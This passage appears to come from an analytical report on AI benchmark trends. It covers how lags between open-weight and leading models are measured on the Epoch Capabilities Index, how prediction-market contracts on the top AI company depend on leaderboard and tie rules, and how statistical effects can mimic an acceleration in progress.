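A speed-up at only one company would also change who leads. If Anthropic and its rivals started from a tie, and Anthropic improved by 28 points a year while they improved by 14, it would be 7 points ahead after six months. No new leader since GPT-4 has had a margin that large. Leads would then last longer even as progress became faster, so a stable first place would not mean that AI had stopped improving.

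### How a gap becomes a lag

People often describe the gap between two models in months instead of points. Dividing the gap in points by the yearly rate of progress gives a quick estimate of the time. Another way is to find when the top model at the time last scored what the trailing model scores now.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, then the best open-weight model on the ECI, on 20 April 2026. It had 151.0 points in the September data, about 7.5 fewer than GPT-5.4 Pro, the leader at the time. Three reasonable rules give three different lags:

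| Rule | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gap divided by 14 points a year | 6.5 months |
| Time since the best score was no higher than Kimi's | 5.0 months |
| Time since the leader was not clearly better than Kimi | about 4.3 months |

The last rule gives a shorter lag because it treats a narrow loss as a draw. Gemini 3 Pro took first place on 18 November 2025, scoring 2 points more than Kimi K2.6 later did. Both scores are uncertain, and if their errors are unrelated, there is roughly an 8% chance that Kimi is the better model. That is too high to call Gemini 3 Pro clearly better, so the rule counts the lag from 11 December, when GPT-5.2 Pro replaced it.

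A lag also grows by a day each day until the trailing side releases something better. By 28 May, Kimi K2.6 was still the best open-weight model, and its lag by the middle rule had grown from 5.0 months to 6.3. Averages over a long period are therefore more informative than the lag on a single day. Epoch AI's published averages are:

| Comparison | Period | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind the best model | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
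| Open-weight models behind the best model | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese models behind US models | from 2023 | 7 months |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

For the 2026 average lag between open-weight models and the leaders, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of resampled fits. The average lag would have been six months if Epoch AI had required a higher score in the main fit. The average score gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

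Epoch AI's comparison of countries uses a different rule, which counts a Chinese model as having caught up when it scores within 1 point of the US model. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest for GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so much of the difference between the average lags of three months for open-weight models and seven months for Chinese models probably comes from the rules.

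The cybersecurity figure comes from Epoch AI's index for that field, which includes many tests that are not part of the general ECI. A model can be further behind in one field than overall. The general figures may also be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and companies with closed models don't always release their best models.

### Betting on the leading company

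People on prediction markets such as Polymarket trade contracts on future events, including which company will have the top AI model on a given date. If a contract that pays $1 when Google is first costs 70 cents, the price implies that Google has about a 70% chance of being first.

A forecasting contract on which company has the best AI model has to name a leaderboard. In late November 2026, Google would have won based on Arena's text table, and Anthropic would have won based on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI would have won based on the ECI scores in Lee's analysis.

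It also needs a rule for ties. Fable 5.1 and Astra both scored 53 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, so a contract settled using that table could have paid out on Anthropic, OpenAI or both. Arena's raw ranks avoid ties. But if a contract had used the best rank each model's confidence interval allowed, Anthropic and Alibaba would have shared first place in early August.

Traders therefore have to forecast what a particular table will show, not which model is best. The tie at 53, for example, came with a change of tests, not a new model. The leading company can also be easier to forecast than the leading model. In late November, nobody could be sure whether Carbon or Argon was really first on Arena, but both belonged to Google.

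A market's record means little without a simple rule to compare it with. The table applies two such rules to the ECI, using the leading company on the first day of each month from March 2024 to September 2026.

| Forecast | Correct one month ahead | Correct three months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The company now in first place will still be first | 22 of 30 (73%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| OpenAI will be first | 21 of 30 (70%) | 20 of 28 (71%) |

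Always predicting that OpenAI would lead worked better for forecasts three months ahead, though this is partly hindsight. That prediction was wrong in each of the last three months, after Fable 5 took the lead. The leaders are also based on the September 2026 scores, which forecasters could not have seen at the time.

A common measure of a market's accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave the current leader a 73% chance of staying first every month would have scored 0.196, and a market adds information only if its score is lower. Thirty months are too few to prove a small advantage. The leader stayed first in 22 of them, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 86%.

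### What can look like acceleration

Because of the winner's curse, the best score rises a little when more companies compete. If the number of equally good models at the top grew from five to 20, the highest ECI score would rise by about 1.3 points through luck alone, assuming unrelated errors with a standard error of 1.8 points. Over a year, that would add about a tenth to the normal rise, which is too little to explain the acceleration of 2024.

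A change of leader can also make the best score rise faster, even if no company has sped up. Suppose one company has 150 points and gains 10 a year, while another has 140 and gains 18. The best score rises by 10 points a year until the second company takes the lead after 15 months, and by 18 points a year after that. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes a similar effect in revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

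Changes in how long companies wait to release models can also distort forecasts. If companies always waited six months, public scores would be about 7 points behind the best internal ones but would rise just as fast. If the wait then shrank from six months to three over the course of a year, the public would see 15 months of progress in 12. The best public score would rise by 17.5 points instead of 14, with no change in the pace of research. If the wait grew instead, progress would look slower.

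A single surprising release has most influence when the trend after the supposed change is short. Anthropic compared the pace before and after several possible break points when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. The results, as reported by hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, depended heavily on the choice:

| Break placed at | Pace before | Pace after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
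| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 |

The later break has little data after it besides Mythos Preview's score. If a model's score is 2 points too high, the error adds 12 points a year to the slope when the break is two months before the model, but only 2 when it is a year before. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. Even if the jump was real, it could have come from an unusually large training run that developers would not repeat for later models.

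*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how often a method for detecting faster AI progress gives a false alarm. In simulations with moderate noise, the method usually detected a real doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up, an alarm should raise that chance to only about 40%, even if the method never misses a real acceleration.
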